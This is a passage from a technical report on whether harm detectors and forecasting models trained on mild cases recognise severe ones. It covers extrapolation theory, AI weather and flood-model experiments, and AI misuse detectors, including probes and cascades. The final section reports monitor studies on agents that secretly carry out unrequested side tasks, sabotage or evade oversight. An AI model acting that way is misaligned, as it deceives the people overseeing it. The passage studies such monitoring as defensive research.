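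Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant leads to a cautious decision. In their experiments, a model predicted the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a model that falls back on averages will abstain. The same rewards would not work for the company, because answering "harmless" every time would give an average reward of $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-4) = 0.95$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining. The penalty for passing a harmful request would have to exceed 99 for the model to send unfamiliar requests to a human by default.

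Another common way to spot unfamiliar inputs, training several networks and checking whether they disagree, isn't reliable either. In a test on a mathematical function, Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks were confidently wrong about points far from the training data, even where those data were enough to determine the right answer.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

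Suppose the company's detector uses a single feature, $x$, which measures how crude the wording of a request is. From the archive it has learned

$$\text{logit} = -4 + 2x,$$

and in the mild harmful requests $x$ ran from 1 to 3. The company raises an alarm at a probability of 0.5. After training, two severe requests arrive. One is blatant, with $x=6$, and the other is careful, with $x=0.5$.

| Request | $x$ | Logit | Probability of harm |
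|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, least crude | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Mild, crudest | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Severe, blatant | 6 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Severe, careful | 0.5 | −3 | 0.047 |

The blatant request is twice as crude as any harmful request in the archive, and the detector gives it a probability of harm close to 1. It scores the careful request lower than any of the mild ones.

A human reviewer would notice something else about the careful request, such as the number of people that the requested help could kill. Call this feature $z$, and suppose that it is 2 for the careful request but was 0 for every request in the archive, harmful or harmless. Adding it to the detector gives

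$$\text{logit} = -4 + 2x + wz,$$

where training has to find the weight $w$. Each training step changes $w$ in proportion to the sum, over the training cases, of

$$(p - y)\,z,$$

where $p$ is the detector's probability and $y$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Since $z$ is always 0, so is the sum, and $w$ never moves from its starting value. If it started at 0, the careful request still scores 0.047. With $w=3$, its logit would be 3 and its probability 0.95. With $w=-3$, the probability would be about 0.0001. All three versions of the detector fit the archive equally well.

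Adding a few mild requests with $z=0.5$ might help, because they would show whether to raise or lower $w$, but adding a million more with $z=0$ would not. A detector can therefore learn from mild cases alone about severe cases that contain more of what made the mild ones harmful, but not about severe cases that are harmful for some other reason.

Xu and colleagues found the same with neural networks. They trained ReLU networks on a linear function, which such networks can in principle extrapolate perfectly. The networks extrapolated well when the training points lay in all directions from the origin, but made much larger errors when one input feature was constant throughout training. They also proved that an idealised network can learn a linear function of $d$ features everywhere from only $2d$ examples, one in each direction along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. No real archive is this well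 arranged, but the result suggests that a developer who can't collect severe cases should look for more varied mild ones before collecting more of the same.

Missing combinations of features cause similar trouble. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. If nearly all the harmful requests in an archive are crude, the data can't separate the effect of crude wording from that of harmful intent.

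According to Rocha and colleagues, a model extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true pattern and its training data reveal that pattern. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag line with 50 teeth, but if it trains on only three of them, it will not reproduce the other 47. For the careful request, the linear detector could represent the right rule by setting $w$ to 3, but its training data do not reveal that rule.

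They go further and argue that a model generalises beyond its data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated them. This is stricter than a detector needs. Some assumption is unavoidable, but the review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes several that are fairly weak. The simplest form of one method assumes that slopes outside the range of the data stay between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. Suppose that the logit rose by between 0.5 and 2 for each unit of crudeness in the archive, and reached 2 at $x=3$. At $x=6$ it would then lie between 3.5 and 8, giving a probability of at least 0.97. The company would catch the blatant request without knowing the exact rule. The assumption does not help with $z$, because the archive contains no slope for it.

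Whether a severe case differs from mild ones in degree or in kind depends on the detector's features as well as on the case. A rain gauge measures 140 millimetres in an hour on the same scale as 20. But if a detector counts crude words, a polite question about a pathogen has nothing in common with a crude request for help with shoplifting. Both severe and mild requests could score highly on a different feature, such as whether the user wants help hurting people. Developers often build detectors on language models, which have already learned many features from other text. Training on mild cases then only has to determine which of these features the detector uses, so a detector built this way may do much better on severe cases than the crude-word example suggests.

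### What removal does to the remaining scores

Removing severe cases from the training data can also distort the scores of similar cases. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the requests it scores at 0.3 are harmful. Suppose 100 requests in an archive have nearly the same features, and 70 are harmless, 10 are mild and 20 are severe. A calibrated detector would score them at 0.30. If the developers delete the severe requests, only 10 of the remaining 80 are harmful, and the detector learns a score of 0.125. With a threshold of 0.2, a detector trained on the full archive would flag requests like these, but one trained after the deletion would miss them.

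In general, if a share $s$ of the harmful cases with given features was severe, then

$$\text{odds after removal} = (1-s)\times\text{odds before removal},$$

where the odds are the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones. If the severe cases looked exactly like the mild ones, $s$ would be the same everywhere, and the developers could repair the scores by dividing all the odds by $1-s$. In practice $s$ is probably highest for the features most typical of severe cases, so the scores fall most where a miss does the most harm.

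The problem would barely show in the company's average score, because deleting twenty of 4,000 harmful requests lowers the base rate by only 0.5%. A calibration test on the remaining archive would miss it too, because the test data lack the same cases. Where severe cases make up a large part of the harmful class, removing them also noticeably lowers the constant that Kang and colleagues observed, which in turn lowers the score for unfamiliar requests.

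Leaving severe cases in the archive with the label "harmless" is worse than deleting them. Such cases can remain when a reviewer doesn't recognise a disguised request, or when developers delete only the severe cases they know about. In the group of 100 requests, labelling the 20 severe ones "harmless" reduces the learned score to 0.10, slightly lower than if the developers had deleted them.

The effect on a rare feature is much larger. Suppose a few careful severe requests, with $x=0.5$ and $z=2$, are labelled "harmless" in the archive. The detector's probability for each is 0.047 and the label is 0, so $(p-y)z$ is positive and training lowers $w$. All the other requests have $z=0$ and don't affect $w$, so these few wrong labels determine it entirely. If $w$ falls to −1, the score of the next such request drops from 0.047 to 0.007, because the detector now treats the clearest sign of a severe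 request as a sign of safety.

### Classification in extreme regions

Jalalzai and colleagues also propose a way to train a classifier for extreme inputs. Instead of the total error, they try to minimise the error among extreme inputs alone,

$$L_t(g) = P(\text{classifier } g \text{ is wrong} \mid \|x\| > t),$$

as the threshold $t$ becomes very large.

Their method separates an input's size, $\|x\|$, from its direction, $x/\|x\|$, which describes the proportions of its features. For example, a storm detector might have one feature for rain and one for wind, both on a suitable scale. A storm with values of 10 and 30 has a size of 10 + 30 = 40, and its direction is one quarter rain and three quarters wind. A storm with values of 100 and 300 has the same direction but ten times the size.

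The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that harmful and harmless inputs both have heavy tails of the same kind, a property called regular variation. On the scale the researchers use, this means that for any large $t$, an input of size $2t$ or more is about half as likely as one of size $t$ or more, and that size and direction are nearly independent among large inputs. The second is that as inputs get larger, the probability of harm approaches a value that depends only on direction.

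Under these assumptions, the best classifier for extreme inputs can ignore their size and use only their proportions. If large storms that are three quarters wind are usually destructive, even larger storms with the same proportions will be too, so what a model learns from the large storms also applies to the larger ones.

The training method has three steps:

1. Put all features on a common scale by rank. A value that only one observation in a thousand exceeds becomes roughly 1,000.
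2. Keep only the $k$ largest of the $n$ training inputs, with their labels.
3. Train a classifier on the directions of these $k$ inputs.

The researchers proved that, with high probability, the resulting classifier $\hat g$ satisfies

$$L_t(\hat g) - L_t^{*} \le \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{C_2}{k} + \text{bias},$$

where $L_t^*$ is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on inputs above $t$, here the size that a fraction $k/n$ of inputs exceed. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ increase with the flexibility of the classifiers and the level of confidence required. As *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) explains, the bias term allows for the possibility that the best classifier at that level is not among the ones the developers considered.

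The guarantee depends mainly on $k$, the number of extreme examples, and hardly at all on the size of the archive. Halving its first term requires four times as many extreme examples. Including less extreme examples increases $k$, but those examples may not follow the pattern of the tail. Jalalzai and colleagues suggest $k=\sqrt n$ as a default, which would be 632 for the company's 400,000 requests.

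The paper tests the method on simulated data, using the 100 largest of 10,000 training points. The error of an ordinary random forest increased on tests restricted to larger and larger inputs, while a random forest trained on directions did better. The paper reports a similar result on 336 proteins, but this is weaker evidence about extremes. Two thirds of the proteins were used for training, so the "extreme" examples were 100 of only about 224.

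Measuring the error in an extreme region also takes extreme examples. Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, studied cross-validation, the rotating split that the company used to score its archive. The usual limit on the uncertainty of the estimated error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Dividing it by the probability of the extreme region, $k/n$, gives $\sqrt n/k$. With $k=\sqrt n$ this equals 1, which is useless for an error between 0 and 1. Aghbalou and colleagues proved a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, or about 0.04 for 632 extreme examples, before multiplying by a constant. Their result requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it applies only to the region that the examples come from, so a developer needs the tail assumption again to draw conclusions about even larger cases.

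The requirement that both classes have equally heavy tails matters a great deal when developers remove severe cases. Suppose that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common, and that the probability of exceeding a size $t$ is $1/t$ for harmless inputs but $1/t^2$ for harmful ones. Above a size of 100, harmless inputs outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, and the ratio keeps growing as the size threshold rises. Jalalzai and colleagues note that the best rule for the most extreme inputs is then to always answer "harmless".

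Deleting the largest harmful cases creates this situation artificially. The largest inputs left in the archive are then all harmless, because only the harmful class has lost its tail. A classifier trained on them will learn to treat all large inputs as harmless. If the tail assumptions hold, developers could avoid this by also removing the harmless cases above the cut-off and training on the largest inputs below it, where no cases from either class have been deleted. The directions that indicate harm among those inputs should also indicate it among larger ones.

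This works only if the developers remove cases by the size of their measurements. The company would remove requests by severity, and some of its worst requests may have ordinary measurements. There is also no reason to expect the features of a text to have regularly varying tails. *Heavy-tailed Representations, Text Polarity Classification & Data Augmentation* (2020) addresses this problem by training a model to convert text into numbers that have such tails. But a text with large numbers in that representation is not necessarily about something harmful.

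Other methods add information about the tail from outside the data, for example by imposing known statistics of extreme events during training. The method of Jalalzai and colleagues needs harmful examples that are at least moderately extreme, and it can generalise from them only to larger cases with similar proportions. It isn't guaranteed to work on a severe request that combines features in a way no harmful example does, just as the linear detector could not catch the careful request.

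## What happened when the strongest storms and floods were removed from training?

Weather and river data provide the clearest evidence on whether a model can learn about severe cases from mild ones. Instruments measure the strength of each storm or flood, so researchers can choose which cases to remove without relying on a reviewer's judgement. They can also legally keep the removed cases for testing. This lets them train the same model with and without the severe events and compare how the two versions perform on real storms and floods.

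The models in these experiments predict quantities, such as the air pressure at a storm's centre or a river's flow. Such a model becomes a detector once its users choose a level for raising the alarm. An error then matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of that level.

### Cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022 that takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts what it will look like six hours later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next step, so a five-day forecast takes twenty steps. They trained the model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

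The lower the air pressure at its centre, the stronger a tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes and typhoons). The researchers made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

| Version of FourCastNet | Snapshots removed from training |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
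| No strong West Pacific cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical West Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

A pressure of 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale, so the model trained without strong cyclones had only storms of Categories 1 and 2 in its training set. Excluding the strong cyclones removed a quarter of all snapshots, which alone might make a model worse. The researchers therefore included random removal for comparison, which left a training set of the same size and mix of seasons but kept every strong cyclone.

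The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights, for 25 models in total. Training each model took about a week on four high-end graphics processors. The test set was 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. More than 20 real cyclones reached Category 5 in those years, but ERA5 understates the intensity of the strongest storms. For each storm, the researchers ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions, so each version produced 255 forecasts per storm.

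The difference was clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version predicted pressures below 970 hPa, although about a day late, and so did almost all of those from the random-removal version. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none went below 980 hPa in five days.

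The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast started a day before the cyclone reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day. Then, once the real storm's pressure fell below the lowest in that version's tropical training data, the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening, and its pressure barely dropped below 980 hPa. When the forecast started a day after the cyclone had passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in the training data. No forecast reached the real storm's lowest pressure. A few got to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

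An alarm set at 970 hPa would therefore have gone off for Lee in nearly every forecast from the full version and in none from the version trained without strong cyclones. An alarm set at 988 hPa would have worked much better for the second version, because its forecasts that started from Lee's weaker phase typically fell somewhat below that level. That version could predict that a storm would become dangerous, but not that it would become one of the worst.

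That is less reassuring for forecasts that started from a cyclone already past 988 hPa. Anyone looking at the current pressure would know the storm was strong, but the forecast would lead them to think the danger was passing. Sun and colleagues also point out that nothing in the output showed the forecast was unreliable.

The usual tests would also have missed the problem. The full, random-removal and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar accuracy on global weather, on tropical weather and on cyclones of Categories 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

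The lack of strong cyclones in training is a better explanation for the model's failure than the popular one, that AI weather models don't obey the laws of physics. The researchers checked the forecasts against a balance that holds in real cyclones between the wind, the pressure gradient and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones, yet the version trained on them could still predict strong storms.

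The gap between training and test was wide: the strongest storms in training were Category 2, and the test storms were Category 5. A model that had also trained on Categories 3 and 4 might have done better. The researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect the result to apply to other AI weather models, because these learn in much the same way, but they present this as speculation.

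Newer models have improved considerably. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models predict a cyclone's path well but are still weak at predicting its intensity. But the models in these comparisons were trained on strong cyclones, so their scores don't show how they would perform without that training. Researchers also dispute how well such models forecast record-breaking weather, and *Beyond the record* (2026) challenges the claim that they generally fail.

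### Strong storms in another ocean

The versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. Each predicted that every test storm in the ocean whose strong cyclones it lacked would strengthen, and for many of these storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong West Pacific cyclones matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. On most of the others it did worse than the full version but clearly better than the version trained without any strong cyclones.

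An alarm at 970 hPa would therefore have caught many Category 5 storms in an ocean where the training data contained no storms above Category 2. Sun and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the model could have inferred the location indirectly from its inputs and learned that storms in the West Pacific never get very strong. Instead, it seems to have learned something about strong cyclones in general.

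The remaining gap may be due to the number of examples. When all strong cyclones were excluded from training, about 51% of the removed snapshots were taken out because of West Pacific storms and only 9% because of North Atlantic storms. A model trained without strong West Pacific cyclones therefore has far fewer strong cyclones overall to learn from.

Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. By pressure alone, the test storms were well within the training range.

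The two kinds of storm work differently, though. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while a mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. A tropical cyclone's strongest winds blow close to its centre, and they rise steeply as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes, very low pressure often comes with fairly light winds. Learning how deep winter lows develop in the North Atlantic therefore did not teach a model how hurricanes develop.

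This fits the earlier distinction between differences of degree and differences of kind, but it also shows how easy it is to misjudge which one applies. Training on severe events that develop in the same way helped FourCastNet, even if those events happened somewhere else. A Category 5 hurricane was therefore closer to an unfamiliar case for the model than a hurricane in a new ocean was, although a chart of pressures might suggest the opposite.

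### Hurricane Harvey without Hurricane Harvey

A more recent experiment seems to contradict the cyclone result. StormGen, the rainfall model in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, was trained on southeast Texas storms with the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, left out. It still generated storms like the missing ones.

StormGen produces many possible continuations of a storm. It starts from the first hours of rain, adds random noise, and turns the noise into a complete sequence of hourly rainfall maps. For each withheld storm, the researchers generated 32 continuations and counted how many came within a factor of 1.25 of the real storm in both duration and peak intensity. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 millimetres an hour, a match had to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 millimetres an hour. Typically,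 about 11 of the 32 continuations (34.4%) matched. The share varied from storm to storm but didn't fall systematically for the most severe ones.

However, the researchers gave StormGen a description of the kind of storm to generate, an "extreme-storm regime" derived from the training data, along with the opening rain. They didn't give it the withheld storm's own duration or peak, so it couldn't copy them. But the test didn't show whether StormGen could work out from the first hours of rain that a storm will become extreme, which a flood detector has to do.

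It is hard to tell how much the description contributed, because the paper's methods section defines neither the description nor the boundary between withheld and retained storms. A useful check would be to give the model the opening rain of an ordinary storm with the same description. If it generated an equally extreme storm, the description would be the main reason for the storm's severity. The boundary also concerned *combinations* of duration and peak intensity, so the training data may have included storms as long as some withheld ones, and others as intense. The paper deserves some caution because a few of its other comparisons use constructed examples or stand-in data, although it does not describe the test on withheld storms this way.

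The Harvey forecast suggests how StormGen would perform as an alarm. From a single hour of rain, the researchers generated 64 continuations and calculated, for each, the average rainfall over two watersheds north of central Houston during the next 24 hours. The median was 268 millimetres, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460. The reference record has 168. An alarm that goes off when at least half of the continuations exceed a chosen level would have been correct at a level of 150 millimetres but false at 250.

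FourCastNet predicted storms that were too weak, while StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet. Overestimating is often safer, but it will also raise more false alarms. The published test can't show how many, because it included only storms that really were extreme. The experiment does show that a model can generate storms beyond the range of its training data on request, which makes it more useful for planning flood defences than for deciding when to issue warnings.

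### Rivers

Hydrologists have run similar experiments on floods, using models that predict a river's flow from the weather and from fixed features of the surrounding land, such as its slope and soil. They usually express flow in millimetres per day, the daily volume of water divided by the area that drains into the river. The standard neural network for this task is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a year of daily weather in order and carries information forward from earlier days.

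In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested the common belief that deep learning models become unreliable in extreme conditions. For each of 498 river basins in the United States, they set a threshold at the five-year flood, the level that the river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any given year. They trained the models only on years in which the river stayed at or below that level, and tested them on years in which it went higher.

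Frame and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that cannot create or destroy water, and two traditional models. They fitted the first traditional model, the Sacramento model, to the same mild years. It represents the ground as a set of connected water stores. Government staff had already fitted the second, the US National Water Model, to a continuous period without leaving out large floods. Frame and colleagues concluded that the belief was wrong, because the neural networks stayed "relatively accurate" and beat the traditional models under almost all conditions.

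Six months later, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues found a mistake in their code. It started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, so it had divided the training and test data incorrectly. *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (2023) reports that, in the new results, the National Water Model was the most accurate for floods rarer than the 25-year level. It had an advantage because it was the only model not restricted to mild years. The neural networks still did better than the Sacramento model, but all three models fitted to mild years lost accuracy at a similar rate as the floods became rarer.

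"Relatively accurate" therefore means that removing the severe floods harmed the neural networks no more than it harmed a traditional model, not that their predictions were good enough to act on. The removal may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because the models were also less accurate for rarer floods when they had trained on an ordinary mix of years, and the experiment had no equivalent of the random-removal version of FourCastNet.

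Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the test on 531 basins with a somewhat different division of the data. They added a hybrid in which an LSTM uses weather data to continually adjust the settings of 16 simple water-store models, which then calculate the flow. The water-store models must account for all the water that enters them, including any extra rain.

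Over the whole test period, the LSTM was slightly better than the hybrid, and both were better than a water-store model alone. For floods above the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than training runs of the same model did. For the rarest floods, all three had a typical error close to 60%.

An error that large can keep even a cautious alarm from going off. Suppose a river's five-year flood is 50 millimetres per day and its 100-year flood is 100. If the model's forecast for the 100-year flood is 60% too low, it will be 40, and an alarm set at the five-year level won't go off. A flood warning system built this way can therefore fail to recognise a severe event, as well as misjudge how severe it is.

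### A ceiling on the forecast

The highest flow the LSTM predicted anywhere was 78.9 millimetres per day, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calculated that it could not have predicted more than 83.9, whatever the weather. It could therefore never trigger an alarm set at 90 millimetres per day. The hybrid did better than the LSTM on the rarest floods in the rainy Pacific Northwest. Of the ten basins there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's limit.

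The hybrid has no such limit and did predict higher peaks, but its water stores release water gradually, which smooths out sudden floods. In two of the largest floods, the recorded outflow from the basin also exceeded the recorded rainfall. Either the rain measurements were too low or melting snow had added water that the model didn't account for. Because the hybrid conserves water, it can't make up for rain that is missing from its input.

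The removal of the large floods may not explain the LSTM's limit. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) found an even lower limit in an LSTM trained on large floods. Their data covered 196 Swiss basins and included a flood of 183 millimetres per day, caused by torrential rain in August 2005. After training, the network could not predict more than 73 millimetres per day.

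The limit follows from the way an LSTM calculates its output. The network in this study had 64 memory cells. Each day, it updates the content $c$ of each cell and calculates a signal $h$ from it:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,g, \qquad h = o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

The three gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ are numbers between 0 and 1. They control how much old content the cell keeps, how much of the new input $g$ it takes in, and how much it passes on. The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so $h$ also lies between −1 and 1, no matter how much rain falls. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the 64 signals plus a constant:

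$$\text{flow} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k h_k \;<\; b + \sum_{k=1}^{64} |w_k|.$$

Training fixes the values of $b$ and the weights $w_k$, which determine the ceiling. If $b$ were 0 and the weights had an average size of 1.14 millimetres per day, the ceiling would be 73 millimetres per day.

In practice, the network's predictions didn't even get that high. Baste and colleagues replaced the rain on some of the wettest days in the test period with amounts that Swiss engineers use for planning, up to a storm expected once in 300 years. The highest prediction was 60 millimetres per day. They then tried 1,000 millimetres of rain per day for several days, far more than is realistic, and the prediction still didn't exceed 60.

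The explanation lies in the gates. During one-day storms, many of the cells were still well short of their maximum, and heavier rain hardly changed this. The input gate was keeping the extra rain out, or the forget gate was discarding what the cell had stored. Suppose that a cell's input gate opens according to

$$i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-0.05\,\times\,\text{rain})}}.$$

The gate is 73% open with 20 millimetres of rain but less than 1% open with 140 millimetres, so a cloudburst adds almost nothing to the cell. A gate like this could fit the training data well if nearly all rainy days there are moderate.

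The same study shows why training doesn't correct the problem. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 millimetres per day. As with the company's twenty severe requests, getting these days right would barely reduce the total error, and adjusting the model to fit them could make it worse on ordinary days. When the researchers tried a training objective that counted the largest errors more heavily, the calculated ceiling rose to about 101, but predictions for the extreme storms did not improve correspondingly, and overall accuracy fell.

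Larger networks and more data helped more:

| LSTM | Calculated ceiling (mm/day) | Highest prediction reached | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Even the best of these networks could not reproduce the largest floods in its training data. Including severe cases does not guarantee that a model will learn from them, and adding a few dozen may make little difference.

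The LSTM also responded too weakly to heavier rain. In the three basins with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow rose by only 6%. Hydrologists would expect flow to rise by at least the same percentage as the rain, because soaked ground can't absorb more water. A hybrid trained on the same basins predicted a 51% rise, and its highest predicted flow was 144 millimetres per day. The LSTM inside the hybrid also levels off, but the water-store models it controls do not.

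This part of the evidence is weaker than a test on real floods, because there are no river measurements for invented storms. Baste and colleagues could only compare the predictions with what hydrologists expect. They also changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine, which may have produced unnatural combinations of weather. The ceiling doesn't depend on the invented storms, because it follows from the network's equations.

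### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Frame and colleagues found that neural networks don't lose more accuracy than traditional models do. That can be true even if, as Baste and colleagues found, the networks' predictions don't keep rising with the rain. Baste and colleagues also remark that researchers in the earlier flood studies interpreted broadly similar scores on standard measures very differently.

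The studies also removed different things. Frame and colleagues and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each river but trained one network on all the rivers together. For example, if the five-year flood is 10 millimetres per day in a dry basin and 60 in a wet one, a flood of 25 in the dry basin counts as extreme and goes into the test set, but the network has trained on many flows of that size in the wet basin. This resembles removing strong cyclones from one ocean, and it probably made the test easier in most basins. In the wettest basins, where no other river had larger floods to train on, the LSTM reached the upper limit of what it could predict.

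FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones had no such examples to learn from. Its task was also harder. A flood model receives the extreme rain as an input and only has to convert it into a flow, whereas FourCastNet had to predict the strengthening of the storm itself, over as many as twenty steps. For example, a real storm's pressure might fall by 4 hPa per step. If the model predicts this correctly down to 988 hPa, but predicts a drop of only 0.5 hPa per step after that, then ten steps later the real storm is at 948 hPa and the predicted one is at 983 hPa. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so after the first error the model always starts from a storm that is too weak.

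FourCastNet could produce pressures this low because it had trained on equally low ones outside the tropics, so an output ceiling like the LSTM's is unlikely to be the cause. It had not learned how a tropical cyclone reaches those pressures. A developer could fix the LSTM's problem by changing the network's design, as the hybrid does, but a different output layer would not have taught FourCastNet about hurricanes.

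### Where to set the alarm

For a detector, the practical consequence depends on the alarm level:

| Event | Alarm level | Model with limited experience of severe cases | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Lee | Below 970 hPa | No alarm in any of 255 forecasts | Alarm in almost all forecasts from the full version |
| Pacific Northwest flood above 90 mm/day | 90 mm/day | The LSTM can never raise the alarm | The hybrid has no fixed limit but often predicts too little |
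| Extreme rain in Switzerland | 70 mm/day | No alarm from the 64-cell LSTM, even with 1,000 mm of rain a day | The hybrid's highest prediction was 144 |

The LSTM in the last row had severe floods in its training data but had learned little from them.

One response is to set the alarm at a weaker storm intensity that the model can predict reliably. An operator using a FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could treat any forecast below 988 hPa as a possible Category 5 storm. This would have caught many of the test storms before they became strong. But the operator couldn't distinguish a Category 3 storm from a Category 5 one, and would have to prepare for the worst each time. Evacuating a city is expensive, and people may stop responding after several storms that turn out to be moderate.

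The company with the AI assistant is better placed in this respect because it can block both mild and severe requests. The risk it faces is closer to the one in the flood example, where the forecast for a 100-year flood was below the level of a five-year flood.

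## Do detectors of AI misuse and misbehaviour recognise harms they were not trained on?

Weather researchers can use air pressure to separate severe storms from mild ones. Requests to an AI system have no comparable measure of severity, so researchers usually test how a detector handles unfamiliar harm by leaving one kind of harm out of its training. They might train it on requests for help with hacking, then test it on requests about chemical weapons or on records of an AI agent doing things its user never asked for. These tests are also relevant to severe cases, because many severe cases differ from mild ones in kind. But the held-out harm is often no worse than the harm used in training.

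### Three designs

Developers mostly build these detectors from language models, in one of three ways.

The simplest is to ask. The developer writes a prompt that describes what counts as harmful, adds the request or the agent's transcript, and tells the model to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the developer can calculate a score:

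$$\text{score} = \frac{P(1)}{P(1)+P(0)}.$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A prompted model needs no labelled examples, although developers often put a few in the prompt. In *StepShield* (2026), removing all the examples of one category of rogue behaviour from such a prompt lowered the model's score for early intervention by only 0.02 on average. The model had presumably learned about the missing category in its general training.

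A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples, usually to give the same kind of one-word answer. This training tends to make the model more accurate on the harms in the examples. The choice of examples can also change what the model treats as harmful.

A probe doesn't ask the language model anything. While the model reads a request, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average these lists over the request to get a single list $z$. A linear probe then computes

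$$\text{logit} = w_0 + w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_Dz_D,$$

and training adjusts only the weights $w$. This is the formula from the crude-word example, except that the features are now ones that the language model has learned for itself. The assistant has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas a separate language model has to read every request again.

Some developers combine the designs to save money. A probe scores every request and passes only those with uncertain scores to a larger model. If scores between 0.1 and 0.9 count as uncertain, the probe would treat the careful severe request from the earlier example, which scored 0.047, as harmless and would not pass it to the larger model.

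### From hacking requests to rogue agents

The most encouraging evidence on fine-tuned classifiers comes from Martin and Roger's *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They trained open-weight Qwen3 models on artificial conversations in which a user either does or doesn't want help with cyber harm, such as breaking into accounts or running scams. They then tested the models on transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks. In some transcripts the agent did only what its user had asked, and in others it also carried out an unrequested side task. For this test, they used a new prompt about side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight.

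Training on the hacking conversations gave 75% of the improvement from training directly on agent transcripts. For example, if the untrained model had an AUC of 0.80 and direct training raised it to 0.92, training on hacking conversations would raise it to 0.89. The transcripts for direct training came from different simulated environments than the test transcripts, so even the directly trained model had to generalise a little.

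Martin and Roger found that training on the hacking conversations, which they considered the closest in subject to the agent transcripts, transferred to those transcripts better than training on any other set they tried. But training on film reviews labelled as positive or negative worked surprisingly well on a different test, in which the model had to spot an AI secretly working on a maths problem while answering a biology question. They attribute this partly to the untrained model's poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from practice at classifying in general and have little to do with harm.

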